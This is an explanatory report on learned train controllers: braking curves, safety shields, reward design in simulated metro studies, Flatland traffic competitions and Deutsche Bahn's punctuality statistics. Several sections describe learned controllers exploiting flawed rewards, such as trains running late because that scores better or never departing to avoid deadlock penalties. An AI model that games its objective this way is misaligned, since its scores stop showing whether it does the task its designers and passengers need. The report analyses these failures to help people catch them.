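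They also asked how the system could take account of a train's actual deceleration while it is braking. This matters for automatic train operation (ATO). In *ETCS Braking curves*, the Czech signalling supplier AŽD explains that its ATO engineers asked whether ETCS would intervene against a train that was already braking gently and steadily and would stop, say, 30 metres short of its target. AŽD found that ETCS could intervene unnecessarily in this case, because two assumptions in the calculation were too restrictive. To avoid such interventions, ATO would have to brake earlier than safety requires, which would lengthen the journey.

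### Shields for learned controllers

Another drawback of a speeding penalty in reinforcement learning is that the controller has to speed before it can learn from the penalty. That is harmless in simulation but not on a real track. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to enforce safety rules during and after training.

The designer first writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Two basic railway rules would be

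G(speed ≤ limit) and G(position ≤ end of authority)

where G means "at every moment". The designer also supplies a simplified model of how the train can respond to each command. The model may leave out energy use and comfort, but it has to include every movement that could affect the rules.

Software then treats safety as a game between the controller, which chooses commands, and the surroundings, which can respond in any way the model allows. It computes the winning region, which is the set of states from which the controller can keep to the rules forever, however the surroundings respond. The shield permits a command only if the train is certain to stay in this region.

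The paper's example is a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and once opened, it must stay open for three seconds. The shield therefore stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The tank is not yet full and no rule has been broken, but it could overflow before the valve can close again.

Trains need the same foresight. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a train that can either accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and that receives a new command at least every T seconds. If x is its position, v its speed and e the end of its movement authority, the train can still stop in time as long as

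x + v²/2B ≤ e

It may accelerate only if it could do so for a full T seconds and still stop:

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e

Suppose the train is moving at 20 m/s with 220 metres left, A and B are both 1 m/s², and T is one second. The train can still stop safely, in 200 metres. If it accelerated for one second, it would have 199.5 metres left but would need 220.5 metres to stop. The shield therefore has to command braking now, although the train is within its speed limit and far from the end of its authority. A proof can establish that this rule always works in the model.

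Designers can place a shield before or after the learner's decision. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe commands to choose from, so the learning algorithm must be able to work with a changing list. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe, so it can protect a controller that has already finished training without changing it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, by Pranger and Könighofer (2026), mentions braking as a simple replacement command.

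When a shield replaces a learner's command, the designer must decide how to score the original command. Suppose the learner requests full power and the shield brakes instead. The designer can penalise the request or give it the reward earned by braking. In the second case, requesting full power near a red signal may score well, so training would not discourage it. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield must stay active after training in both cases, because even a penalty does not guarantee that the learner will stop making unsafe requests. A good score with a shield is therefore not evidence that the controller would be safe without one.

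Despite this theory, shields are still uncommon. Pranger and Könighofer attribute this to a shortage of convenient software and of the expertise needed to build a suitable model. Their software computes the risk of each command and blocks those above a threshold that the designer chooses. One of their code examples sets the threshold at a 5 percent chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. A railway could never accept that figure, but the example shows that a shield can be designed to tolerate some risk too.

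### Learned train controllers with shields

One shielded train controller from 2024, called S-PPO, drove a simulated train over 1,975 metres of Beijing's Yizhuang Line. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning algorithm that limits how much the controller changes at each update. The controller chooses among the four classical driving modes. Before each chosen mode takes effect, the software checks whether it would take the train above the ATP speed curve on the next stretch of track, at most 30 metres long. If so, the software removes that mode and draws another from those remaining. Checking one short stretch at a time can be enough because the ATP curve already allows for the braking distance ahead.

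With its best reward design, S-PPO used 21.13 kWh and arrived within 0.06 seconds of the planned 130 seconds. That was about 5 percent less energy than the 22.32 kWh used by the ordinary PPO controller, which had the same reward design and was just as punctual but was trained with a penalty instead of replacement commands. S-PPO also made fewer unsafe requests during training. It made five or fewer in 44 percent of runs, compared with 12 percent for the ordinary controller.

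The comparison probably overstates S-PPO's advantage. The ordinary controller lost only one point for each unsafe request, while a good journey could earn up to 500 points at the end, so a larger penalty might have narrowed the gap. S-PPO still made more than five unsafe requests in over half of its training runs, which shows that replacing unsafe commands does not teach a controller to stop requesting them.

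A newer controller from Tokyo uses a safety filter, another name for a shield, to override commands that would break a speed limit or leave too little room to brake. Sophia University's *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework* describes the work by Mingyu Lyu and Masafumi Miyatake, published in March 2026. The controller retains information about earlier moments of the journey, which helps it allow for delays in the motors and brakes. It also learns from examples of expert driving before it starts learning by trial and error.

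The researchers simulated sections of about 2 km with slopes, changing speed limits and required arrival times. Miyatake reports that the controller learned faster and performed better than four widely used learning algorithms, including PPO. Its energy use was comparable to the theoretical minimum calculated by dynamic programming, a method that finds the best run when conditions are known exactly. The university gives no percentages for either comparison. It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the filter, the memory or the expert examples. Like the S-PPO results, these come only from simulation, so they do not show how well the filter would work on real rails.

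### Shields that learn about the train

A shield that always assumes the worst brakes too early on most days. Feng and colleagues propose adaptive shields, which start with cautious assumptions and relax them as measurements come in. In one of their train models, the actual acceleration is

a = θu + φ

where u is the commanded acceleration, θ is the fraction of it that the train achieves and φ is a constant disturbance. The shield knows neither θ nor φ, but keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. It counts only on the braking rate that these bounds guarantee.

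Suppose the train can command braking of 1 m/s². At first, the shield assumes that at least 70 percent of this takes effect and that a disturbance of up to 0.1 m/s² pushes the train forward. That leaves at least 0.6 m/s² of braking, so the shield allows 333 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements raise the first bound to 90 percent and lower the second to 0.05 m/s², at least 0.85 m/s² remains and the stopping distance falls to 235 metres. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee becomes probabilistic, and designers have to decide how much risk of a wrong bound they will accept.

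This could recover much of the capacity lost to cautious margins, but it suits some unknowns better than others. The model assumes that θ and φ stay the same for the whole journey, but wet leaves can reduce grip within a few metres. A braking test on dry track would therefore make the shield more permissive just before a slippery cutting. Another of the paper's models handles unknown slopes by assuming that they change only gradually with distance, and loosens its bound as the train moves away from its last measurement. That assumption works for slopes because engineers build them to change gradually, but grip often changes suddenly. An adaptive shield for real trains would need cautious assumptions about the track ahead, however well the train has just braked.

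### What a shield leaves out

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield keeps to the rules as long as the world behaves as the model allows. If the world departs from the model, the game counts as won, because no controller could be expected to win against moves its designers had ruled out. That convention is sensible for a proof, but at Talerddig the accident would have started with such a departure. The shield also needs accurate information about the train's state. If its sensors place the train 50 metres behind its true position, the shield may let it keep accelerating 50 metres too far, even with a perfect model.

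A shield does not make a train useful either. The only safety condition in Feng and colleagues' train models is x ≤ e, meaning that the train has not passed the end of its authority. A train that never leaves the platform satisfies this condition, along with every ATP limit and collision rule, so it would pass any test of the safety rules alone. Trains would also pass if an engineer kept lowering the assumed braking rate until they could only crawl.

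Service therefore needs its own requirement with a deadline, such as "The train departs within 60 seconds of receiving a movement authority with its doors closed", so that an observer can tell when the train has failed to meet it. "The train eventually departs" is too weak, because however long the train has waited, it might still leave later. A shield could not guarantee departure by the deadline, since a motor may fail or the control centre may withdraw the authority. If this requirement conflicts with safety, the train should wait. Designers can leave departure to an objective function that penalises delay, as long as they also test that the train completes its journeys within the timetable with its shield switched on.

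## Where learned driving departs from what was intended

A train can keep to every speed limit and still arrive late. In *How to ensure a safe control strategy?*, Zhao (2023) trained a shielded controller to drive a simulated train on Chengdu's Line 17, and published the reward, the weights and the results in enough detail for others to check. Zhao, Xun and colleagues (2025) later described the same design in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Autonomous Operations With a Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Urban Rail Transit*. The figures below come from the 2023 paper.

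### The controller and its reward

At each step, the controller receives the train's position, speed and running time. It then outputs a number between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full power). The simulated train weighs 337.8 tonnes and can accelerate or brake at up to 1.2 m/s².

When the shield rejects a command, a search program simulates the safe alternatives a few steps ahead and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. A second neural network learns to copy the best complete journeys, so that the finished controller should need the shield less often. Zhao built two versions, one using the learning algorithm DDPG and the other SAC. Both use the same reward, but SAC also gets a bonus for varying its actions, which keeps it exploring.

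The reward consists almost entirely of deductions:

| Term | When it applies | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Traction energy | While the train draws power | −3 per unit |
| Recovered energy | While the train brakes | +3 per unit |
| Arrival time | At the end of the journey | −15 per second early or late |
| Speed | At every step before the end | −25 × the gap between the speed in that step and the overall average speed |
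| Comfort | When acceleration changes faster than a threshold of 3 | −10 |

Weighting energy drawn and energy recovered equally is sensible. Suppose a train draws 10 units to speed up and recovers 6 when it brakes. With both weighted at 3 points per unit, it loses 12 points. If recovered energy earned 6 points per unit, the train would gain 6 points each time it sped up and braked, and a controller could collect points by repeating this. *PriEco-DRL*, the study of electric buses, avoids the problem by giving no reward for recovered energy.

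Zhao's reward has no term for speeding, because the shield takes care of that. Zhao compares this with eleven earlier studies of learned train control, which dealt with speeding in several ways:

| What the researchers did about speeding | Studies |
|---|---|
| Deducted points | 4 |
| Made the train brake | 2 |
| Put the limit in the train model, but did not mention it in the learning algorithm | 2 |
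| Set a safety score to zero | 1 |
| Treated the run as infeasible | 1 |
| Restarted the simulation | 1 |

In one of the four studies that deducted points, the penalty was a single point. Zhao objects that designers can't tell what a penalty will do until they run several simulations, which rules out tuning it on a real railway.

Shields can also enforce the wrong rule. Zhao explains the method with an example in which a train's speed must always stay above 1 km/h and below 119 km/h. Read literally, the lower limit forbids the train from stopping at a platform. Zhao presumably meant it to apply only between stations, but software would enforce the rule as written.

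### Late trains and a flattering energy comparison

Neither version exceeded the speed limit in the reported runs, but on one section with a planned time of 86 seconds, one version averaged about 136 seconds and the other about 106. Zhao allows a margin of 30 seconds, which the slower version exceeded. On the last five of the line's eight sections, 19 of the 20 average times were later than planned, but most were less than ten seconds late.

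The energy figures for the simulated and real trains aren't directly comparable, because the simulated figures subtract the energy recovered in braking and the real ones don't. Zhao had no data on how much energy the real trains recovered. On a section with a planned time of 138 seconds, both versions arrived within two seconds of the plan on average. They used 13.9 and 11.3 units of energy, compared with 48 for a real train, an apparent saving of more than 70 percent. But a real train that drew 48 units and recovered 30 would appear in the table as 48, while a simulated train driven the same way would appear as 18.

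The real train's energy figures also look odd. They are identical for three neighbouring sections, at 63 units in one direction and 48 in the other, although the planned times range from 105 to 172 seconds. On the longest of these sections, one version of the controller used 75 units against the real train's 63, even after subtracting recovered energy. The controller may well save energy, but the size of the saving can't be determined from this comparison.

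### Why the trains might run late

The weights make it unlikely that the train runs slowly to save energy. The penalty is 15 points for each second of lateness and 3 for each unit of energy, so the train would have to save five units for each extra second. If the units are kilowatt-hours, that is far more than the 0.13 to 0.28 kWh per second saved by the 200-tonne train in the earlier worked example, and the Chengdu train is less than twice as heavy.

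Learned driving may also be too cautious. In *Safety constrained reinforcement learning method*, a simulation study of road vehicles, He, Li and Wu (2025) report that high safety penalties often have this effect. But Zhao's reward has no safety penalty.

That leaves the speed term. Zhao lists 54 steps for a section with a planned time of 104 seconds, where one version averaged 119. If the train's speed differs from the average by 3 m/s in a typical step, the speed term costs

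54 × 3 × 25 = 4,050 points

The penalty for arriving 30 seconds late is only 450. This estimate is an inference, not a result from the paper, and it assumes that the software measures speed in metres per second and time in seconds, because Zhao doesn't give units with the weights.

A large penalty causes delays only if the train can reduce it by running late. The example here is a 1,500-metre section with a planned time of 100 seconds, so the planned average speed is 15 m/s. The train accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², with no resistance or energy recovery, and the journey has 54 steps of equal length. The table compares a punctual run with one that never exceeds 15 m/s, to show whether running late reduces the penalty.

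| | Punctual run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 18.4 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Journey time | 100 s | 115 s |
| Average gap from 15 m/s | 3.5 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| Points lost for speed | 4,722 | 1,013 |
| Points lost for lateness | 0 | 225 |
| Points lost for energy | 48 | 32 |
| Total points lost | 4,770 | 1,270 |

The train must start and finish at a standstill, so to arrive on time it has to exceed its average speed mid-journey, which the speed term penalises. The slow run arrives 15 seconds late but loses 3,500 fewer points than the on-time run, and lower energy use accounts for only 16 of those points.

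Zhao's phrase "overall average speed" could also mean the average the train actually achieves, but the slow run would still score about 1,550 points higher. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, also favors the slow run. With Zhao's discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty 54 steps away counts for only 58 percent of its value at departure.

This explanation could be wrong, depending on the units the software used. If it measured energy in kilojoules, the slow run's energy saving would be worth about 57,000 points, and energy would explain the delay after all. If it divided speeds by a maximum of, say, 40 m/s before applying the weight, the speed term would shrink so much that the punctual run would score better. The delays would then need a different explanation, such as poor training.

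### Wrong objective, failed learning or poor transfer

A learned controller may run late for three quite different reasons, and each needs a different remedy:

- **Wrong objective:** the late run scores better than a punctual one. Further training would make the controller better at running late, so the designer has to change the reward.
- **Failed learning:** a punctual run would score better, but training did not find it. More training or a better algorithm may help.
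- **Poor transfer:** the controller drives well on the track where it trained and badly elsewhere. It needs experience of more varied track.

To tell the first two apart, researchers can calculate the written reward for the late run and for a punctual run on the same track. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend a similar comparison. Of the road-driving papers they examined closely, most judged controllers by measures other than the reward, such as collisions, which makes it hard to tell a bad reward from incomplete learning. Zhao plots the reward during training, but only to compare learning algorithms.

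The results on the 86-second section suggest that failed learning played some part. Both versions had the same reward, yet their averages differed by 30 seconds. SAC's exploration bonus might explain some of the gap, but at least one version probably failed to find the best available run. Both ran late, which is also consistent with a wrong objective, so both causes may have contributed.

Zhao's transfer test also rules out the explanation that the train could not have gone much faster. Zhao took controllers trained on the last section of the line and ran them on the other seven without retraining. One of them covered the 86-second section in 95 seconds, faster than the average for either version trained on that section.

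Elsewhere the transferred controllers did much worse. The table gives five of the fourteen results. The last column comes from a separate test in which Zhao replaced the controller's commands with constant full power.

| Planned time | Time taken | Shield interventions | Interventions at constant full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 s | 95 s | 48 | 92 |
| 104 s | 120 s | 18 | 42 |
| 138 s | 293 s | 0 | 66 |
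| 259 s | 500 s | 0 | 133 |
| 276 s | 1,147 s | 38 | 143 |

On the 276-second section, the train took more than 19 minutes. The cause is easier to find on the 259-second section, where versions trained on that section with the same reward averaged 268 and 294 seconds. Most of the transferred controller's much longer time must therefore come from poor transfer.

The full-power test shows why reaching the next station is weak evidence of a shielded controller's ability. The test applies constant full power, so the controller makes no decisions, and the shield and search program take over whenever the train would otherwise go too fast. On the 104-second section, they intervened at 42 of 54 steps. Zhao therefore counts a transfer as successful only if the train completes its journey with far fewer interventions than in this test.

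This is a good safeguard against crediting the controller for what the shield did, but it ignores punctuality. Zhao counts the 293-second run on the 138-second section as a success because the shield never intervened. A slow train rarely needs the shield, so few interventions can mean either skilled driving or very slow driving. Zhao does acknowledge that the experiment is not rigorous and shows only that the controllers may transfer.

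Zhao's robustness test has a similar weakness. Zhao randomly altered some of the commands and compared the resulting speed curves with the originals, using a correlation coefficient that equals 1 when two curves have the same shape. The coefficients were above 0.985. But a train running at exactly half its original speed along the whole line would also give a coefficient of 1, even though its journey would take twice as long.

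### Eight checks for a reward function

Designers can catch some of these problems before training begins. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on learned road driving. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, and failing any of the other four is a warning. The table applies all eight checks to Zhao's reward.

| Check | Zhao's reward |
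|---|---|
| Does it reward a way of driving rather than an outcome, without a guarantee that this is harmless? | Yes, the speed term does. |
| Does it rank journeys as people would? | Probably not: in the worked example, a late run beats a punctual one. |
| Does it accept the same risks as people would? | Doubtful for long delays. |
| Does it encourage any bad habit that appears after training? | Possibly, since slow running reduces the speed penalty. |
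| Does it leave out something people want? | Yes, it has no term for stopping accuracy. |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | Partly, because the speed and arrival terms both concern timing. |
| Did the designer adjust it until the controller behaved well? | Zhao does not explain how the weights were chosen. |
| Does the paper describe the whole problem? | It gives the weights and discount factor, but no units for the weights. |

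The first check is for reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that should help the controller learn. Shaping is tempting on a railway because, if the controller is scored for lateness only on arrival, it is hard to tell which of its many commands should change. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers. In one, a racing car was rewarded for staying near the centre of the track, and its developers admitted that this kept it from taking the best line through corners.

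Shaping can be harmless if it doesn't change which behaviour scores best. Suppose a train earns one point for each metre forward and loses one for each metre back. Without discounting, every completed 1,500-metre journey earns 1,500 points, so the points guide the learner without favouring one completed run over another. The total from Zhao's speed term, however, depends on how the train drives, so it can make a late run score better. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately from any shaping and reporting the scores for both.

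For the third check, Knox and colleagues use indifference points. They compare a certain outcome B with a gamble that leads to a better outcome C with probability p and otherwise to a worse outcome A. The reward treats the two options as equal when

G(B) = p·G(C) + (1 − p)·G(A)

where G is the total score for a journey.

Suppose a train is catching up with another. If it slows down early, it will arrive 10 seconds late for certain, which costs 150 points for lateness. If it keeps going, it will arrive on time provided the train ahead moves off, but otherwise it will have to stop and will arrive 60 seconds late, which costs 900. Looking only at the arrival term, the two options are equal when

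−150 = p·0 + (1 − p)·(−900)

which gives 1 − p = 1/6. The controller should therefore keep going whenever the risk of having to stop is below about 17 percent. Passengers with a tight connection might want a much lower risk, because a minute's delay could be far more than six times as bad as ten seconds. A designer who agreed could make the penalty grow faster for long delays.

Knox and colleagues applied the same method to road driving. They could calculate scores for nine reward functions, and seven of these scored a car that crashed halfway higher than one that stayed parked. None of the nine required a car to be safer than the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers, although one was for a racing game. Zhao's reward can't be checked this way for accidents, because it leaves speeding to the shield and has no term for a collision.

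The fifth check also raises a question about the comfort term in Zhao's reward. The train can accelerate or brake at no more than 1.2 m/s², so even a switch from full power to full braking changes acceleration by only 2.4 m/s². If the software compares one step with the next, the change can never reach the penalty threshold of 3. If it divides the change by the step length, which averages about two seconds on the 104-second section, the result is usually smaller still. With these units, the comfort penalty would almost never apply, so the reward would do little to protect standing passengers.

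Developers can also check for problems after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises them to record real measures of performance separately from the reward. The delays in Zhao's results are visible only because Zhao recorded journey times this way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward, which usually require a new reward, from gaps in the learning environment, which usually require a fix to the simulator or extra constraints. A shield is one such constraint, so it can't correct a reward that favours arriving late.

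### Inferring what the designer meant

A possible remedy is to stop treating the written reward as the final word. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in those situations:

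P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true score)

The true score is the average score that the behaviour produced by the written reward in training earns under the true reward. β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The software then infers from the written reward which true rewards are plausible.

Suppose a designer tunes a reward for a train on dry track and forgets about sliding wheels. One plausible true reward ignores sliding, while another deducts 500 points for it. The wheels never slide on dry track, so both lead to the same driving, and the written reward gives no reason to favour either. If the train later reaches wet leaves, a cautious planner scores each possible run under both rewards and chooses the one whose lower score is highest, so it would brake earlier and more gently.

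Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a simulated robot in a grid of dirt, grass and target squares. They then added lava, which the written reward did not cover. A robot that followed the reward as written often crossed the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings during training but conflicting readings on the new terrain, and the robot using inverse reward design headed for a target that both sensors identified. A train's wheel sensor and radar would be similar, since their readings can match until the wheels slide.

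The method has serious limits. It has to solve many planning problems, which is slow in complex settings. The experiments used only rewards that are weighted sums of features and a simple model of how designers make mistakes. Cautious planning also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, so a train might slow down or stop wherever the track looks new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask its designer instead.

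Inverse reward design would not fix Zhao's speed term either. The method assumes that the written reward works well where the designer developed it, but Zhao's controllers ran late on the sections they were trained on. If the reward does favour slow running, the method might infer that the designer wanted late trains. It is better suited to new conditions, such as slippery rails, than to a reward that already fails in training.

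### How much evidence there is

There is little direct evidence that learned train controllers exploit their rewards. Zhao's study used simulation, and the explanation based on the speed term depends on assumptions about units. Someone with the original software could settle the question by scoring a punctual run and a late one.

Recent train studies add little evidence that learned driving departs from what was intended. *Practical intelligent automatic train operations* (2025), the study of Xi'an Metro Line 9, warns that some existing algorithms may not adapt as trains wear, which could strain the brakes and make the ride less comfortable. That would be a failure to adapt to new conditions rather than a wrong objective. In *An Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning Control Strategy for Traction Dual Rectifiers* (2026), Liu, Tang and colleagues redesigned a reward after a learned controller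 performed poorly when operating conditions changed. But their controller regulates a high-speed train's power supply rather than driving the train, and they tested it in simulation and on a hardware test rig. Sophia University's description of its 2026 train controller focuses on the method's benefits.

This lack of reports is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. Knox and colleagues learned how the reward was designed in eight of the road-driving papers they reviewed. In all eight, the researchers had adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues suspect that this process catches the most obvious failures before publication. It could also fit the reward too closely to the tested conditions, so that problems would appear only under different ones.

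## Objectives for the whole network: punctuality, cancellations and passengers

A train will arrive late if the control centre holds it outside a junction to let another train through, however well its controller drives. Traffic management therefore needs its own objective. Railways can choose from several, and the choice can affect which train goes first at a junction.

### Six measures at one junction

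Suppose an express with 400 passengers is 7 minutes late and a local train with 50 passengers is 4 minutes late. They reach a junction at the same moment. If the express goes first, the local waits 3 minutes. If the local goes first, the express follows a slower train and loses 5 minutes. Neither train makes up time afterwards, and the railway counts a train as late if it is at least 6 minutes behind schedule. Forty of the local's passengers want to change to an hourly train, which they will catch if the local is 4 minutes late and miss if it is 7 minutes late.

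| Measure | Express first | Local first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total delay of both trains | 14 min | 16 min | Express first |
| Knock-on delay, which one train causes another | 3 min | 5 min | Express first |
| Trains on time | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Local first |
| Missed connections | 40 | 0 | Local first |
| Delay weighted by passengers on each train | 3,150 min | 5,000 min | Express first |
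| Delay of passengers at their final destination | 5,270 min | 4,840 min | Local first |

Total delay and knock-on delay rank the two orders the same way because the trains reach the junction a combined 11 minutes late whichever goes first. The share of trains on time is higher if the local goes first, because the express has already missed the six-minute limit and delaying it by another five minutes or more does not change the share.

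The last two rows both count passengers, but they give different results because a train's delay differs from a passenger's. Forty people on the local lose nothing if they catch their connection and an hour if they miss it. To use the last measure, the control centre has to know roughly how many people are on each train and where they are going. The numbers also change during the day. If the express carried 40 people late in the evening and the local carried 200, none of them changing trains, delay weighted by passengers would favour the local, with 1,280 minutes against 1,680.

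### Cancelling late trains

Deutsche Bahn, Germany's state-owned railway, publishes the share of its long-distance trains that arrive less than six minutes late. The rate fell from 74.4 percent in 2015 to 60.1 percent in 2025, according to a news agency report in Daily Sabah (2026). The threshold is generous compared with Switzerland's three minutes, as Logan (2025), in *Just 56,1 percent of DB trains were punctual in July*, points out. A bigger weakness is that the rate leaves out cancelled trains:

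punctuality rate = trains on time / trains that ran

If 60 of 100 trains are on time, the punctuality rate is 60 percent. If the company cancels 10 of the late trains and the rate leaves them out, it rises to 60 out of 90, or 66.7 percent, although no train has arrived any earlier. Suppose each cancelled train would have carried 400 people and arrived 20 minutes late, and the next train gets them there an hour late. Those 4,000 people each lose another 40 minutes, about 2,700 hours in total. They can also overcrowd the next train. NPR's *Germany's train service is one of Europe's worst* (2025) describes a Munich–Berlin train at double capacity after a last-minute cancellation, with half the passengers standing for more than four hours.

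In 2025, the magazine Der Spiegel alleged that Deutsche Bahn was cancelling delayed trains to improve its punctuality statistics. Logan's *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats* summarises the magazine's two examples. On 11 September, the company cancelled a delayed express at Cologne. On 16 September, it cancelled a Munich–Hamburg express and blamed a staff shortage, but according to Der Spiegel, internal chat messages showed that the aim was to improve punctuality. Staff told the magazine that both trains continued to their destinations without passengers.

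Deutsche Bahn denied that it generally cancels usable trains to improve its statistics. It acknowledged using its discretion in the two cases and said this made sense because passengers had other ways to travel. In a written statement to NPR, it objected that the magazine had relied on dispatchers' chat messages rather than the data behind the statistics. Osna.fm's *Train Punctuality* reports that the train drivers' union GDL called leaving trains out of the rate an "open secret" among staff.

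The company and the magazine therefore disagree mainly about motive. Chat messages are good evidence of what some dispatchers thought they were doing, but not of how common the practice was. Railways also have ordinary reasons to cut a late train short. An expert explains in Science Media Center's *Wie wird die Bahn wieder pünktlich* (2025), the transcript of a press briefing, that if a train doesn't reach its turning point in time, it has to turn back early, or its next trip has to run late or be cancelled. If the two expresses did run empty, cancelling them freed no track, but skipping the station stops may have brought them to their next passengers sooner.

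The motive can't be determined from the statistics either, but they show how much omitting cancelled trains could affect the punctuality rate. Long-distance punctuality in the first half of 2026 was 58.7 percent, according to 24 Chasa's *Въпреки шефски обещания под 60% от влаковете в Германия спазват разписанията* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Deutsche Bahn* (2026) reports that Deutsche Bahn cancelled 8 percent of long-distance trains for all or part of their route over the same period, three percentage points more than a year earlier. If the rate left out all of these trains, counting them as late would lower it to about 54 percent. The drop would be smaller if the rate already included some of the partly cancelled trains. osna.fm's *German Rail's Disruption Crisis* (2026) cites internal data with a higher share, nearly 11 percent of daily trains from January to May, which may reflect a broader definition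 of disruption.

Counting cancelled trains as late would remove the reward for cancelling them. In the example with 100 trains, the rate would stay at 60 percent. It would rise to 65 percent if the cancellations allowed five other trains to arrive on time, so a dispatcher would still get credit for a cancellation that helped. But the corrected rate counts a cancelled train the same as one that arrives seven minutes late, so a dispatcher could cancel a train that has already missed the limit without lowering the rate.

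To measure that effect on passengers, the railway has to track their journeys. Deutsche Bahn publishes a separate measure of passenger punctuality that takes connections into account, according to Logan. Such a measure can count a cancellation as a long delay for everyone who had planned to take the train. But if it reports only the share of passengers who arrive within some limit, further delay to those already past the limit again has no effect on the result. Average delay per passenger includes that further delay.

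A railway can also protect its timetable at the expense of passengers from elsewhere. Switzerland bars German trains that are more than 15 minutes late, according to the broadcaster DW, and about 90 percent of Swiss trains are on time. The ban keeps German delays from spreading to Swiss trains, but people on a barred train presumably have to change to another one. The ban may be the right decision if it spares enough passengers in Switzerland from delays. The Swiss punctuality rate isn't enough to judge this, because it doesn't include the time lost by people who had to change.

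### Flatland and its 2020 competition

Researchers study these decisions in Flatland, a simplified railway simulator. Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues (2020) explain in *Flatland-RL* that the Swiss Federal Railways wanted a quick way to test ideas for automated traffic management, because experiments in its full physical simulator took too long. The Swiss network carries more than 10,000 trains a day over more than 13,000 switches.

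Flatland's map is a grid of cells, each with room for one train. At every time step, a train can go forward, turn left or right at a switch, stop, or continue what it was doing. Trains can't reverse on open track. If two trains on a single track meet head-on, they are in deadlock. Both stay there until the simulation ends and block every other train that needs that track.

*Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) reports on a contest to bring as many trains as possible to their destinations in as little time as possible. Trains broke down at random for 20 to 50 steps, so a plan made at the start soon went out of date. In the version for reinforcement learning, each train lost one point for every step before it arrived, even if it had not yet entered the map. All trains earned one extra point if every train arrived. A team scored between 0 and 1 on each map, and its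 total was the sum over all the maps it could complete in eight hours.

| Team | Method | Score | Trains that arrived | Maps attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | Search | 297.5 | 98.6% | 363 |
| JBR_HSE | Learning | 214.2 | 78.5% | 336 |
| Netcetera | Learning | 181.5 | 88.1% | 229 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | Learning | 127.9 | 66.4% | 230 |

The winning team searched for a plan directly. Its software ranked the trains, found the quickest route for the first, then fitted the others one by one around the routes already planned. It then repeatedly replanned small groups of trains, keeping a new plan only if the total travel time fell. When a train broke down, the software replanned the trains scheduled to use the same switches after it. The teams that used machine learning trained controllers whose input covered only part of the track ahead. Laurent and colleagues say the search methods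 did better because they could coordinate all the trains centrally.

JBR_HSE ranked above Netcetera, although a smaller share of its trains arrived, because it got through 107 more maps. The shares are not directly comparable, since the later maps were larger and harder, but the example shows how much a ranking can depend on how the score adds up results. A railway would hardly accept a system that left more than a fifth of its trains short of their destination, however quickly it planned.

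Learning has since come closer to search. In a new competition in 2021, which gave trains different speeds and a timetable, the best learning entry scored 27.9 and the best search entry scored 141.0. *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later described a learned controller that saw much further along the track and scored 125.3. Only 66.4 percent of the controller's trains arrived, compared with 88.0 percent for the competition winner. All these results come from simulation.

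### Trains that stay at home

Losing one point per step gives a controller little guidance, so the teams using reinforcement learning added shaped rewards. Laurent and colleagues warn that if the penalties are too strict, trains may learn never to enter the map, since a train that stays out cannot cause a deadlock. They also warn that if a reward for an intermediate goal is too large, trains may keep collecting it and never reach their destination. Laurent and colleagues do not say how often either happened.

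In the first phase of training, Jiang and colleagues combined the competition's reward with 5 points for arrivals and a penalty of 2.5 for deadlocks, both scaled by the number of trains. Only 79.0 percent of the trains departed and 70.0 percent arrived. In the second phase, they dropped the competition's reward and added one point for departures. Departures rose to 99.2 percent and arrivals to 86.2 percent.

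The share of departed trains that arrived hardly changed, falling from 89 to 87 percent. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from trains that previously had not departed. The new reward may not explain all of the improvement, because the second phase continued from the first and the controller also had more practice.

Holding trains back can be sensible when the map is crowded. JBR_HSE trained a separate program to predict whether each train would arrive. The team at first let a train depart only if the predicted chance was above 92 percent, then lowered this threshold as time passed. Netcetera called its own controller too cautious because it kept too few trains on large maps. In Flatland, a train held at its origin loses one point per step, the same as a train on its way. On a real railway, holding a train may leave passengers with no other way to travel.

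### When waiting, arriving or deadlock scores best

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) used Flatland to test shields for several trains at once. When two trains approach a single track from opposite ends, either can safely enter if the other waits. If each train has its own shield and must be safe whatever the other train does, both have to wait.

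Adalat and colleagues solve this with contracts, which are sets of promises such as "train 1 yields to train 2". Each train's shield can rely on the other train's promise because software has checked the whole set in advance. In the Flatland task, the software certified 337 of 4,097 possible contracts as safe. In simulations, shields with contracts earned more reward than separate shields and nearly as much as a shielded system that controlled all trains centrally.

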